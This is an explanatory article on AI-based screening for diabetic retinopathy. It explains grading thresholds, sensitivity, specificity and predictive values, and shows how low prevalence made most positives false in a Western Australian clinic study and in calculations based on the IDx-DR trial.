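# AI screening for diabetic retinopathy in routine practice: specificity, prevalence and positive predictive value

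## Diabetic retinopathy, AI screening and the measures used to judge it

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Bone (2026), in *Diabetic retinopathy*, lists it among the leading causes of sight loss in working-age adults. Health services can screen people with diabetes for it because the damage shows up in photographs of the retina. Trained people have read most of these photographs. Software has done part of the reading in Scotland since 2011, and in the United States it has been able to do all of it since 2018, sorting patients into those who should see an eye specialist and those who can wait for their next screening. How well it sorts them is hard to state because services define the disease differently and "accuracy" can mean several different percentages.

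Years of high blood sugar weaken the walls of the retina's capillaries, which bulge into tiny pouches called microaneurysms and leak blood (haemorrhages) and fatty deposits (exudates). As capillaries close, parts of the retina run short of oxygen, and fragile new vessels grow in response. These can bleed into the eye or pull on the retina. Fluid may also collect in the macula, the central area used for reading and recognising faces. This swelling, diabetic macular edema (DME), can occur at any stage of DR. Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, note that it often causes no symptoms until it affects central vision, and that early detection and treatment can prevent most sight loss from DR. A service that waits for patients to report symptoms will therefore see many of them late.

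England's National Health Service (NHS) invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over for eye screening, except people who cannot perceive light and women who have diabetes only during pregnancy. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, the programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, about 83% of those invited. By 2009–10, according to the same review, DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age people in England, as it had been for at least fifty years. Better diabetes care probably contributed to this change. The United States has no national programme, and estimates of the share of adults with diabetes who keep up with recommended eye examinations range from under half to a little under two-thirds. Much of the American interest in AI comes from that gap, because a camera in a family doctor's office can reach people who never book an eye appointment.

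### Grades and referral definitions

Clinicians commonly use five grades of DR. An eye with no visible damage has no DR, and an eye with only microaneurysms has mild DR. The "4-2-1" rule defines severe DR as more than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in each of the four quarters of the retina, beaded veins in at least two quarters, or clearly abnormal small vessels within the retina in at least one. Moderate DR is anything between mild and severe. Proliferative DR begins when new vessels grow. Clinicians grade DME separately because it can accompany any of these grades.

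Trials use a finer scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). Level 10 means no DR and level 20 means microaneurysms only. Levels 35, 43 and 47 mark increasing damage, and severe disease starts at 53. The English programme grades retinopathy as R0 (none), R1 (background), R2 (pre-proliferative), R3A (active proliferative) or R3S (proliferative disease that treatment has stabilised). It grades the macula separately, as M1 if disease is present and M0 if not.

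A screening test needs a single line across these scales, with referral on one side. Three such lines recur in the literature.

| Target | What counts as disease | Lowest retinopathy grade included | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild DR (mtmDR) | ETDRS level 35 or higher, DME, or both, in at least one eye | Level 35 | US device trials |
| English referable DR | R2, R3A or M1 | R2, roughly level 43 | English screening programme |
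| Sight-threatening DR | Severe or proliferative DR, or DME | Severe, level 53 | Picking out people who need prompt specialist care |

The American and English thresholds treat one sizeable group differently. A person at level 35 has some haemorrhages or exudates as well as microaneurysms. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) classes this as moderate DR and counts it as mtmDR, so a US device should refer the person. The NHS grading guidance, last updated in December 2025, classes the same level as mild (R1) and recalls the person in a year. Both choices are defensible. The NHS guidance puts the risk of progressing to proliferative disease within a year at about 6% around this level, against 11% and 21% for the next two bands up. American guidance recommends closer follow-up at level 35 and reserves immediate evaluation for level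 53 and above or for DME.

"Referral" can also mean being sent to different services. In England, patients with a lower-risk R2 result first go to digital surveillance, a clinic that takes further photographs at shorter intervals, while those with higher-risk R2 go to a hospital eye service and those with R3A go there urgently. The English M1 grade is based on signs visible in a flat photograph, such as a patch of exudates at least half the size of the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), or on reduced vision with microaneurysms or haemorrhages near the centre. US trials have also measured retinal swelling itself, with stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Two studies of "referable DR" may therefore include rather different patients.

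### What happens at a screening visit

In an American clinic, the camera operator needs no background in eye care. Operators in the trial of IDx-DR, the first system the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised, took a four-hour training course. For iPredict-DR, the newest, the FDA (2026) clearance summary allows for at most half an hour of self-training. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, and sends them over the internet to the company's server.

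The software first checks whether the pictures are usable. IDx-DR does this with a separate algorithm that tests focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view. It responds within seconds, so the operator can retake poor pictures immediately. If three attempts fail, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils. About a quarter of the participants in its trial needed them.

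Usable photographs go on to the diagnostic algorithm, which typically produces a score, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the evidence of disease. The system reports a positive result if the score is above an operating threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more people with disease but also sends more people without it to a specialist. Raising it does the reverse. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to an algorithm at one particular threshold, and the same algorithm could have produced different figures at others. The clinic usually sees only the result, not the score. With iPredict-DR, a positive finding in either eye makes the patient's result positive.

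The visit can end with one of three results. When IDx-DR reached the market, the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that the clinic should refer patients with a positive result to an eye care professional and rescreen those with a negative result in 12 months. The third result, "insufficient quality", means that the photographs were ungradable and does not count as a negative. The FDA's warnings for the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, require the clinic to retest or refer these patients, because someone whose eyes yield no result even after drops may have a cataract or sight-threatening DR.

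### How the software learns to grade

Most of these systems rely on neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, or weights. Training needs photographs that human experts have already graded, typically hundreds of thousands of them, according to Jukić and colleagues. The network scores a photograph, and the training program compares the score with the experts' grade and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, the scores come to track the grades, without anyone having to write a rule for what a haemorrhage looks like. Developers then check the network on photographs that they kept out of training, since a network can do well on familiar images by memorising them. IDx-DR has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. Most of these detectors are neural networks, which its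 developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A second algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient. In either design, the software learns to reproduce the graders' judgements of disease, including where they drew the line between mild and moderate.

### Autonomous and triage use

A service can act on the AI result in two ways. In autonomous use, the result decides referral and no clinician reads the photographs. The FDA has authorised this use, which suits a primary care office with no eye specialist nearby. In triage use, the AI reads the photographs first and passes its positives to a human grader, who decides. Scotland's programme works this way, and Singapore runs SELENA+ in a similar semi-automated model. England still relied on up to three levels of human graders when the Retinal Physician review appeared in 2026. Chen and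 Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, do not rank the two uses and argue that the better choice depends on local staffing, connectivity and capacity for treatment. The distinction matters when reading accuracy figures because a false positive in autonomous use leads to an unnecessary specialist appointment, while in triage use it may only take up a grader's time.

The list of authorised products in the United States is short. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, a copy of the FDA's records for this class of device, showed eight authorisations in August 2026, covering successive versions of four systems:

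- IDx-DR, first authorised in April 2018, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore
- EyeArt, from Eyenuk (August 2020), which reports sight-threatening DR as well as mtmDR
- AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health (November 2022), which gained clearance for a handheld camera in 2024
- iPredict-DR, from iHealthScreen (July 2026)

Europe has more authorised systems. A scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union*, found 13 with the CE mark, the certification for sale in the EU, as of October 2025, including IDx-DR, EyeArt, RetCAD and Mona DR. However, authorisation is a poor guide to how widely the systems are used. Jukić and colleagues cite an American analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023.

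### The two-by-two table

Evaluators score a screening system by comparing its results with a reference standard, the diagnosis they have agreed to treat as the truth. For IDx-DR, the reference standard came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, where three readers graded wider and better photographs than the AI received. Every patient then falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented clinic in which 1,000 people with diabetes all have gradable photographs and the target is mtmDR.

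| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 68 (true positives) | 92 (false positives) | 160 |
| AI negative | 12 (false negatives) | 828 (true negatives) | 840 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the people screened who have the disease at that time: 80 of 1,000, or 8%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 828 of 920, or 90%. Each is calculated only among people with the same true disease status. Trial reports and press releases usually lead with these figures.

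A patient knows the test result but not whether they have the condition, so the relevant measures are calculated from the rows. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are right, here 68 of 160, or 42.5%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are right, here 828 of 840, or 98.6%. In this clinic, a negative result is very reassuring, but a positive one is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

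The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the share of disease-free people who test positive, here 85% over 10%, or 8.5. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio, raising them from 80:920 before the test to 68:92 among those who test positive.

All of these numbers depend on the reference standard and its threshold for referral, so a PPV means little without the definition of disease used to calculate it. Suppose that 30 of the 68 true positives were at ETDRS level 35 with no disease at the macula. Under the English definition, those 30 people do not have referable DR, so they count as false positives and the PPV drops from 42.5% to about 24% (38 of 160), even though the software, photographs and patients are the same.

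People most often confuse two rates based on the 92 false positives. The false-positive rate (one minus specificity) is the share of people without disease who test positive, here 92 of 920, or 10%. The false discovery rate (one minus PPV) is the share of positive results that are false, here 92 of 160, or 57.5%. Papers and news reports often describe either one as "the false positives". A reader who hears of a 10% false-positive rate may well conclude that nine in ten referrals are correct, when in this clinic about four in ten are.

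The trial behind iPredict-DR's clearance shows the same split. Its 54 false positives made up 8.2% of the 656 participants without mtmDR and 22.7% of the 238 positive results. FDA rules for this class of device require companies to evaluate PPV and NPV as well as sensitivity and specificity, so an American clearance summary should let a reader work out both percentages. Journal articles are less uniform, and some use yet another denominator. A large evaluation in London's screening programme, for example, gave false-positive rates among people with no visible retinopathy, which leaves out everyone with mild disease.

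## How a specific test can be wrong most times it says yes

Between December 2016 and May 2017, a primary care practice in Midland, Western Australia, tried an AI grading system on 193 patients with diabetes. The system picked out 17 for referral, and 15 of them did not need it. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reported a specificity of 92% and a PPV of 12%. The PPV was low despite the high specificity because only two of the 193 patients had disease serious enough to refer.

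The practice, which had four doctors, saw 216 patients with diabetes in those six months and invited all of them. The 193 who agreed had an average age of 55. Two nurses with a week or two of training took one to three photographs of each eye, centred on the macula, in 10 to 15 minutes per patient. The photographs went to a server, where a neural network and a set of rules together sorted each patient into "disease" or "no disease" in under three minutes. The doctor received the result by email. An ophthalmologist also read every patient's photographs. Kanagasingam and colleagues used this reading as the reference standard and sent it to the doctor whenever it differed from the AI result.

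Disease here meant moderate or worse DR. The ophthalmologist found one person with moderate DR and one with severe DR. Another eight had mild DR, and 183 had none.

| | Moderate or worse DR | Mild DR or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| AI negative | 0 | 176 | 176 |
| Total | 2 | 191 | 193 |

Specificity is 176 of 191, or 92.1%. PPV is 2 of 17, or 11.8%.

Six of the 15 false positives were in people with drusen, yellowish deposits under the retina that are unrelated to diabetes but look like exudates. Others came from reflections off a dirty lens or uneven light at the edge of the picture, which the system's quality check had failed to catch. The system also mistook the natural sheen of the retina around the optic disc and macula for exudates. It graded all eight people with mild DR correctly, so the false positives apparently all came from people with no retinopathy.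 Kanagasingam and colleagues suggest further training on drusen and sheen, which seems sensible. But if retraining had removed all six drusen errors and changed nothing else, specificity would have risen to 95%, and nine of the remaining 11 positives would still have been wrong.

The larger cause was that so few patients had the disease. The system's specificity in Midland was almost the same as the 93% its developers had measured earlier on a database of retinal images. Kanagasingam and colleagues explain that researchers had preselected the images in such databases so that roughly one in three showed disease. In Midland, one person in a hundred had it. If a third of the 193 patients had had referable disease, and the system had still caught every case and wrongly flagged 7.9% of everyone else, it would have produced 64 true positives and about 10 false positives, for a PPV of 86%.

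The paper describes this as a high rate of false positives driven by low incidence. Strictly, the false-positive rate was only 7.9%, but the low prevalence raised the false discovery rate to 88%.

### From counts to a formula

The same kind of counting gives the general rule for a clinic that screens *N* people, a share *p* of whom have the disease, using a test with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*.

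- N × *p* people have the disease, and the test finds a share *Se* of them. That makes N × *p* × *Se* true positives.
- N × (1 − *p*) people do not have it, and the test wrongly flags a share (1 − *Sp*) of them. That makes N × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) false positives.

Dividing the true positives by all the positives cancels N:

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

With the Midland figures (*p* = 2/193, *Se* = 1, *Sp* = 176/191), this gives back 2/17.

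The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Prevalence is the probability of disease before the test, and PPV is the probability after a positive result. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, illustrate this with a study of liver scans. Three-quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver, and 88% of the positive scans were right. If the same scan were used in a group where a quarter had an abnormal liver, only 45% of the positives would be right. Altman and Bland conclude that predictive values from one study "do not apply universally".

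For the same reason, the PPV from a study that deliberately recruited people with disease is a poor guide to the PPV in a clinic. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, a guide to statistics for eye research, recommends taking only sensitivity and specificity from such a study and entering them in the formula with the prevalence among the people who will have the test.

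The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds of disease after a positive result = odds before the test × *Se* / (1 − *Sp*)

The last term is the likelihood ratio. In Midland it was 1 divided by 15/191, or 12.7. The odds before the test were 2 to 191, and multiplying by 12.7 gives 2 to 15. A positive result was strong evidence because it made the odds of disease almost 13 times higher, but they had started so low that disease was still unlikely. Altman and Bland likewise note that a high likelihood ratio may show that a test is useful without making a positive result a good sign of disease.

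The table below applies the formula to a test with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which give a likelihood ratio of 11.25. Counts are per 1,000 people screened.

| Prevalence | People with disease | True positives | False positives | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 79 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 76 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 72 | 56% | 98.8% |
| 25% | 250 | 225 | 60 | 79% | 96.5% |
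| 33% | 330 | 297 | 54 | 85% | 94.9% |

As prevalence falls, from the bottom row of the table to the top, false positives rise only from 54 to 79, because most people in every row are free of disease and the test wrongly flags 8% of them. True positives fall from 297 to 9. A clinic with little disease therefore produces somewhat more false positives than a trial of the same size, but far fewer true positives.

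By the odds form, a positive result is as likely to be right as wrong when the odds of disease before the test equal one over the likelihood ratio. This corresponds to a prevalence of 1 / (1 + likelihood ratio). For this test that is 1/12.25, or 8.2%, and at any lower prevalence most positives are false.

*The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests (1914)*, an unsigned medical article, already illustrated this problem with a hypothetical blood test for polio or meningitis that was correct in 95% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it. Among 1,000 feverish patients, 20 of whom had the disease, there would be 19 true positives and 49 false ones, so about 70% of the positives would be wrong. The article also suggested that doctors overrate new tests because the trouble and expense lead them to test mainly patients who probably have the disease. In such patients, a positive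 result is usually right even if the test is mediocre. Developers can overrate their software for the same reason if they test it on a collection of images with disease in a third of them.

The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of AI screening. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* uses the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. In a population where 8.4% have the condition, 1,000 tests would give 254 positives, and 188 of them would be false.

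### How specific the test would have to be

For a PPV of 50%, the true positives must equal the false positives. Setting *Se* × *p* equal to (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) and solving for specificity gives:

*Sp* = 1 − *Se* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

A PPV of 80% allows only one false positive for every four true positives, so the amount subtracted from 1 is a quarter as large as for a PPV of 50%. These results assume a sensitivity of 90%.

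| Prevalence | Specificity needed for a PPV of 50% | Specificity needed for a PPV of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 70.0% | 92.5% |

At 10% prevalence, an unremarkable specificity of 90% is enough for about half of positive results to be correct. At 1% prevalence, the test can reach that proportion only if it wrongly flags no more than about nine in every thousand people without disease. The Midland system wrongly flagged 79 per thousand. The clinic had two true cases, so the system could produce at most two false positives if half of its positive results were to be correct, and it produced 15.

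British clinicians have long used a benchmark that falls inside this range. According to *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* (Scanlon, 2017), a 1995 meeting of the British Diabetic Association settled on a specificity of 95% for DR screening tests. If a test just meets that standard and has a sensitivity of 90%, half of its positive results are wrong when the prevalence of referable disease is 5.3%, and most are wrong when the prevalence is lower.

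Better sensitivity would raise PPV only slightly. At 1% prevalence, increasing the sensitivity of the test in the first table from 90% to 100% raises its PPV from 10.2% to 11.2%, because it adds one true positive per thousand people, compared with 79 false positives. Halving the false-positive rate from 8% to 4%, with sensitivity still at 90%, raises PPV to 18.5%.

Raising the operating threshold would increase specificity, but it would also miss more true cases, which raises the specificity needed to reach a given PPV. If the higher threshold cut sensitivity from 90% to 45%, a PPV of 50% at 1% prevalence would require a specificity of about 99.5% instead of 99.1%, and the service would miss more than half of the people it is meant to find. In a low-prevalence clinic, a PPV above 50% therefore requires software that distinguishes drusen, glare and sheen from real disease much more reliably,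 and changing the threshold on the same software may not be enough.

### Negative predictive value and overall accuracy

None of the 176 people with a negative result in Midland had referable disease, so the NPV was 100%. Reports on screening tests often give high NPVs, but these are less impressive when few people have the disease. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, a test that called everyone healthy would miss every case and still have an NPV of 99%, because 990 of every 1,000 people would not have the disease.

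Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, has the same weakness. In Midland, the empty test would also have scored 99% on this measure, because it would have been correct for 191 of the 193 patients. The AI system was correct for 178, or 92%. The empty test would therefore rank higher on accuracy, even though it would have missed both patients who needed a specialist.

The manual page for the statistics package MedCalc, *Diagnostic test (2x2 table)*, gives accuracy as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence). At 1% prevalence, specificity therefore has 99% of the weight. If the sensitivity of a test with 92% specificity fell from 90% to 10%, its accuracy would fall only from 92.0% to 91.2%. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, warns of the same problem in AI for rare diseases, where a model can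 reach high accuracy by predicting the most common class for nearly everyone. It recommends that researchers report how many patients were in each class rather than accuracy alone.

Comparing NPV with the risk before the test is a fairer way to read it. At 1% prevalence, a person has a 1 in 100 chance of referable disease before testing. A negative result from the test with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity lowers that chance to about 1 in 900, while a negative result from the empty test leaves it at 1 in 100. The two NPVs, 99.9% and 99.0%, look almost identical, even though only the first test reduces the risk, by a factor of about nine.

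Altman and Bland suggest judging a test partly by how much its result changes the probability of disease. In Midland, a positive result raised that probability from 1% to 12%. An ophthalmologist who examined all 193 patients would have found one case in every 97 people. Examining only the AI positives would have found the same two cases, at a rate of one in every eight or nine people. Kanagasingam and colleagues thought the system could make screening more efficient, provided that an ophthalmologist reviewed its positives before any referral.

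### What sets prevalence in a clinic

The prevalence in the formula is the share of people attending screening who have undetected referable disease. It is usually lower than the share among everyone with diabetes, largely because screening services leave out people whose disease they already know about. Scotland suspends people from its programme while they attend an eye clinic for diabetic eye disease, and England does not invite people who are under an ophthalmologist for it. According to Scanlon, England had 3.08 million people with known diabetes in 2015–16 but offered screening to only 2.59 million, because of this rule and a few others, such as one for the terminally ill. Of the 2.14 million who came, the programme referred about 60,000, or 2.8%, with disease above the English threshold.

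Repeated screening lowers the prevalence of referable disease further. Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues (2014), in *Rates of referable eye disease*, followed the Scottish programme through its first five years, from 2006 to 2010, when human graders read the photographs. The programme counted as referable any proliferative DR, severe DR on the Scottish scale (for instance, at least four blot haemorrhages in both the upper and the lower half of the retina), or haemorrhages or exudates close to the centre of the macula. It found referable disease in 7.0% of the people it screened in 2006 and 6.0% in 2007, and the rate then stayed at 4.3% from 2008 to 2010.

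The fall could have happened without any improvement in people's eyes. A first round of screening finds disease that has built up over years, and those patients then leave screening for the eye clinic. Later rounds can find only people who have developed referable disease since their last visit, plus any cases that earlier rounds missed. By 2009 more than nine in ten of the people attending had been screened before. Looker and colleagues found referable disease at 6.9% of first screens and 3% of fourth or fifth screens. An AI system introduced into a well-run programme will therefore screen a population with less disease, and have a lower PPV, than the same system in a place with no previous screening.

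Referable retinopathy is also more common in people who have had diabetes longer. In 2008, Scots with type 2 diabetes and no retinopathy had typically had diabetes for about five years, compared with 13 years for those with referable retinopathy. Referable disease was about three times as common in type 1 diabetes, which tends to begin earlier in life, as in type 2. Looker and colleagues attribute this mainly to duration, since the difference disappeared after they adjusted for duration, age, sex and screening method.

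Referable eye disease is uncommon in people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues (2012) examined the first screening results of 43,523 newly diagnosed people and found referable disease in 1.9%. The share was 1.4% among those screened within three months of diagnosis and 2.7% among those screened more than two years after diagnosis.

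The next table uses the formula to calculate PPVs for some of these Scottish prevalences, again with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%. These PPVs are not results from an AI system in use, and they depend on the simplifying assumption that the test performs equally well in every group.

| People screened in Scotland | Referable disease | Calculated PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, within three months of diagnosis | 1.4% | 14% |
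| Anyone attending a fourth or fifth screen | 3% | 26% |
| Type 2 diabetes, all screened in 2010 | 3.6% | 30% |
| Anyone attending a first screen | 6.9% | 45% |
| Type 1 diabetes, all screened in 2010 | 11.0% | 58% |

Within one country, a positive result from the same test could be right one time in seven in one group of patients and more than half the time in another. A single PPV for a whole service averages over groups like these. Lange and Brunner (2013), in *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials*, argue that researchers should calculate predictive values separately for each risk group. They cite an older analysis of exercise tests for heart disease in which the same abnormal result meant a 94% chance of disease in the highest-risk group and a 0.3% chance in the lowest.

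In retinal screening, an obvious way to form such groups is by each patient's last result. *The influence of background diabetic retinopathy in the second eye*, a study of 19,044 people, shows how much these groups can differ.

Over a median follow-up of 41 months, referable disease developed in 3.2% of people whose first screen was clear, 8.3% of those with background retinopathy in one eye and 28.2% of those with it in both. *Screening Intervals for Diabetic Retinopathy and Implications for Care* cites a Liverpool study of 305 people with type 1 diabetes and clear eyes, in which 0.3% had developed sight-threatening DR after one year and 3.9% after five.

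Scanlon reports that findings like these led the UK National Screening Committee to recommend in 2016 that people at low risk attend screening every two years instead of every year. This should also somewhat raise the PPV of any test the programme uses, because more disease has time to develop between visits and low-risk people account for a smaller share of visits.

Midland's 1% prevalence looks low next to the Scottish and English figures. Kanagasingam and colleagues call a rate like theirs the norm in primary care, but it is hard to say why it was so low because they don't report how long their patients had had diabetes or how many had recently seen an eye specialist. Chance may be part of the reason. With two cases among 193 people, the true prevalence in patients like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%. If services more often see 3% to 7%, as Scotland did, a test with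 the same specificity would have a PPV of roughly a quarter to a half, which is still low but well above 12%.

### How certain the 12% is

Kanagasingam and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 18% for their PPV. This is surprisingly narrow for a proportion based on 17 people, two of whom had the disease.

The most direct check is to treat the 17 positives as 17 draws, each with the same unknown chance of being a true case, and find which values of that chance are compatible with getting two true cases. The resulting exact binomial interval runs from about 1.5% to 36%, more than three times as wide as the printed one. If the true PPV were 1.5%, two or more true cases would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 36%, two or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Even the upper end is below 50%, so the finding that most positives were wrong still holds, but 12% is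 only a rough estimate of the PPV.

The paper does not explain how its authors calculated their interval, but a formula from Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study*, reproduces it. The method works with the natural logarithm of the odds that a positive is right, which avoids impossible results such as a PPV below zero. The variance of this quantity is:

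(1 − *Se*) / *Se* × 1/*n*₁ + *Sp* / (1 − *Sp*) × 1/*n*₀

Here *n*₁ is the number of people with disease and *n*₀ the number without. In Midland the estimated sensitivity was 100%, so the first term is zero. The second term is (176/15)/191, or 0.061. Its square root is 0.248, and multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% interval gives 0.486. The log odds are ln(2/15), or −2.015. Subtracting and adding 0.486, then converting back to percentages, gives 7.6% to 17.8%, which rounds to the printed 8% to 18%.

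That calculation leaves out two sources of uncertainty. The sensitivity term is zero because the system found both cases, but finding two out of two doesn't prove that it would never miss one. The formula also deliberately omits uncertainty about prevalence. Mercaldo and colleagues designed the method for case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many people with and without disease to include and have to take the prevalence from another source. But in Midland, the only estimate of prevalence came from the same two cases.

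The printed interval leaves out the uncertainty in prevalence, but this can be added back. The variance of the log odds of prevalence, estimated from two cases and 191 non-cases, is 1/2 + 1/191, or 0.505, about eight times the 0.061 used for the printed interval. Adding the two variances widens the interval to between 3% and 37%, close to the exact one. Nearly all the uncertainty about the PPV therefore comes from having only two people with disease in the sample. The printed interval gives the range for the PPV only if exactly 2 in every 193 people had referable disease and the system caught all of them.

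This mistake is easy to make because MedCalc uses the same formula for its standard intervals around predictive values, so a researcher could get the narrow interval without choosing the method. Lange and Brunner simulated studies in which researchers estimate prevalence from a sample but treat it as known. The 95% intervals contained the true PPV only about 80% of the time. The simulated studies had a prevalence of at least 5% and at least 50 people with disease, so intervals from a study with two cases may well contain the true PPV even less often.

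The system's sensitivity is even less certain than its PPV, because the study had only two cases, both of which the system caught. The paper states that a confidence interval "cannot be generated", but the exact method gives a 95% interval of 16% to 100%. The lower limit is 16% because a system with that sensitivity would still catch two out of two cases about 2.5% of the time (0.16 × 0.16 is roughly 0.025). A system that missed half of all cases would catch both in a quarter of such studies.

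Kanagasingam and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but still describe the system as effective in ruling out disease. Two cases are too few to support that claim. All 176 negative results were correct, giving an exact interval for the NPV of 98% to 100%, but calling everyone healthy would have given an NPV of 99%. Specificity was the only measure estimated reasonably precisely, at 87% to 96%, because 191 people contributed to it. Estimating sensitivity as precisely at this prevalence would require screening thousands of people.

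## Trials that contain more disease than clinics do

Midland's two cases were too few to measure sensitivity, and adding healthy patients would not have helped. If a system's true sensitivity is about 87%, a trial with 20 cases will usually measure it to within 15 percentage points, and a trial with 200 cases to within five.

Abràmoff and colleagues ran the IDx-DR pivotal trial, which supported the FDA's 2018 authorisation. They needed 149 people with more than mild diabetic retinopathy to have at least an 85% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 75%, if the true figure was 85%. By a similar calculation for specificity, they needed 682 people without it. At a prevalence of 20%, a trial would have to enrol about 745 people to find 149 cases. At 5% it would need nearly 3,000, and at 1% nearly 15,000. Every participant would also need a second, more elaborate set of photographs and a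 retinal scan.

Enrichment makes such a trial affordable by recruiting people who are more likely than average to have the disease. A convenient marker is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Recruiting patients from eye clinics would be quicker, but Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) object in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* that it fills a trial with the kinds of disease that clinicians already find easy to recognise. A blood test can select patients whose eyes nobody has examined.

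### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of DR. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone with a history of retinal surgery, laser treatment or eye injections. Half of the participants had lived with diabetes for 11 years or more.

Practice staff took the photographs for the AI. A certified photographer then widened each participant's pupils and took an OCT scan and four stereoscopic pairs of photographs per eye, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the staff's photographs. Three readers at the Wisconsin reading centre graded the photographer's images without seeing the AI results, and the majority decided each grade. The main analysis used disease visible in the stereoscopic photographs. IDx, the system's maker,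 funded the trial, but an outside firm held the locked software and the results until the data were final.

Partway through the trial, its statistician, who could see neither the AI results nor the disease grades, started enrichment, in which practices sought out patients with an HbA1c above 9% or high fasting blood sugar. The final analysis covered 819 people, 319 of them recruited through enrichment. It excluded eight people who did not complete the procedures, 40 without a full reading-centre grade and 33 whose photographs the AI could not use.

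| Recruitment | mtmDR | No mtmDR | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 403 | 500 | 19.4% |
| Enriched | 101 | 218 | 319 | 31.7% |
| All | 198 | 621 | 819 | 24.2% |

Abràmoff and colleagues give the overall prevalence as 23.8%, although 198 of 819 is 24.2%. They also call the sample representative of Americans with diabetes, which may be fair for age, sex and ethnicity, but the recruitment rule raised the overall prevalence. The 19.4% prevalence among people who joined without enrichment is a better guide to what these practices would see.

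The AI results compared with the reading centre's as follows:

| | mtmDR | No mtmDR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The observed sensitivity was 87.4% and the observed specificity was 89.5%. The main reported figures, a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), come from a statistical model. The paper presents the sensitivity as beating an endpoint of 85%, but the formal test was against 75%, and the interval is consistent with a true sensitivity a few points below 85%.

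The system caught everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative disease. It missed one of the 29 people with macular edema visible in the photographs. So at least 24 of its 25 misses must have been people at level 35 without such edema, whom the English programme would not have referred.

### PPV at other prevalences

The FDA's summary of the trial, which Innolitics reproduces, gives a PPV of 72.7% (173 of 238) and an NPV of 95.7%. In Midland, two of 17 positives were correct, although the two systems had similar specificities.

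Putting the published sensitivity and specificity into the PPV formula gives the following results per 1,000 people screened:

| Prevalence of mtmDR | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% (trial without enrichment) | 169 | 75 | 69% |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 51% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 33% |
| 1% | 9 | 92 | 9% |

Enrichment explains little of the trial's high PPV, which falls only from 73% to 69% without it. The PPV is higher than in a low-prevalence clinic mostly because nearly one in five of the patients recruited in the ordinary way had mtmDR. In Scotland, human graders found referable disease in only 6.9% of people attending their first screen. The gap is partly due to mtmDR starting at a milder level than the Scottish threshold. The trial's reference photographs also covered more of the retina, and many of the Americans had probably gone years without an eye examination.

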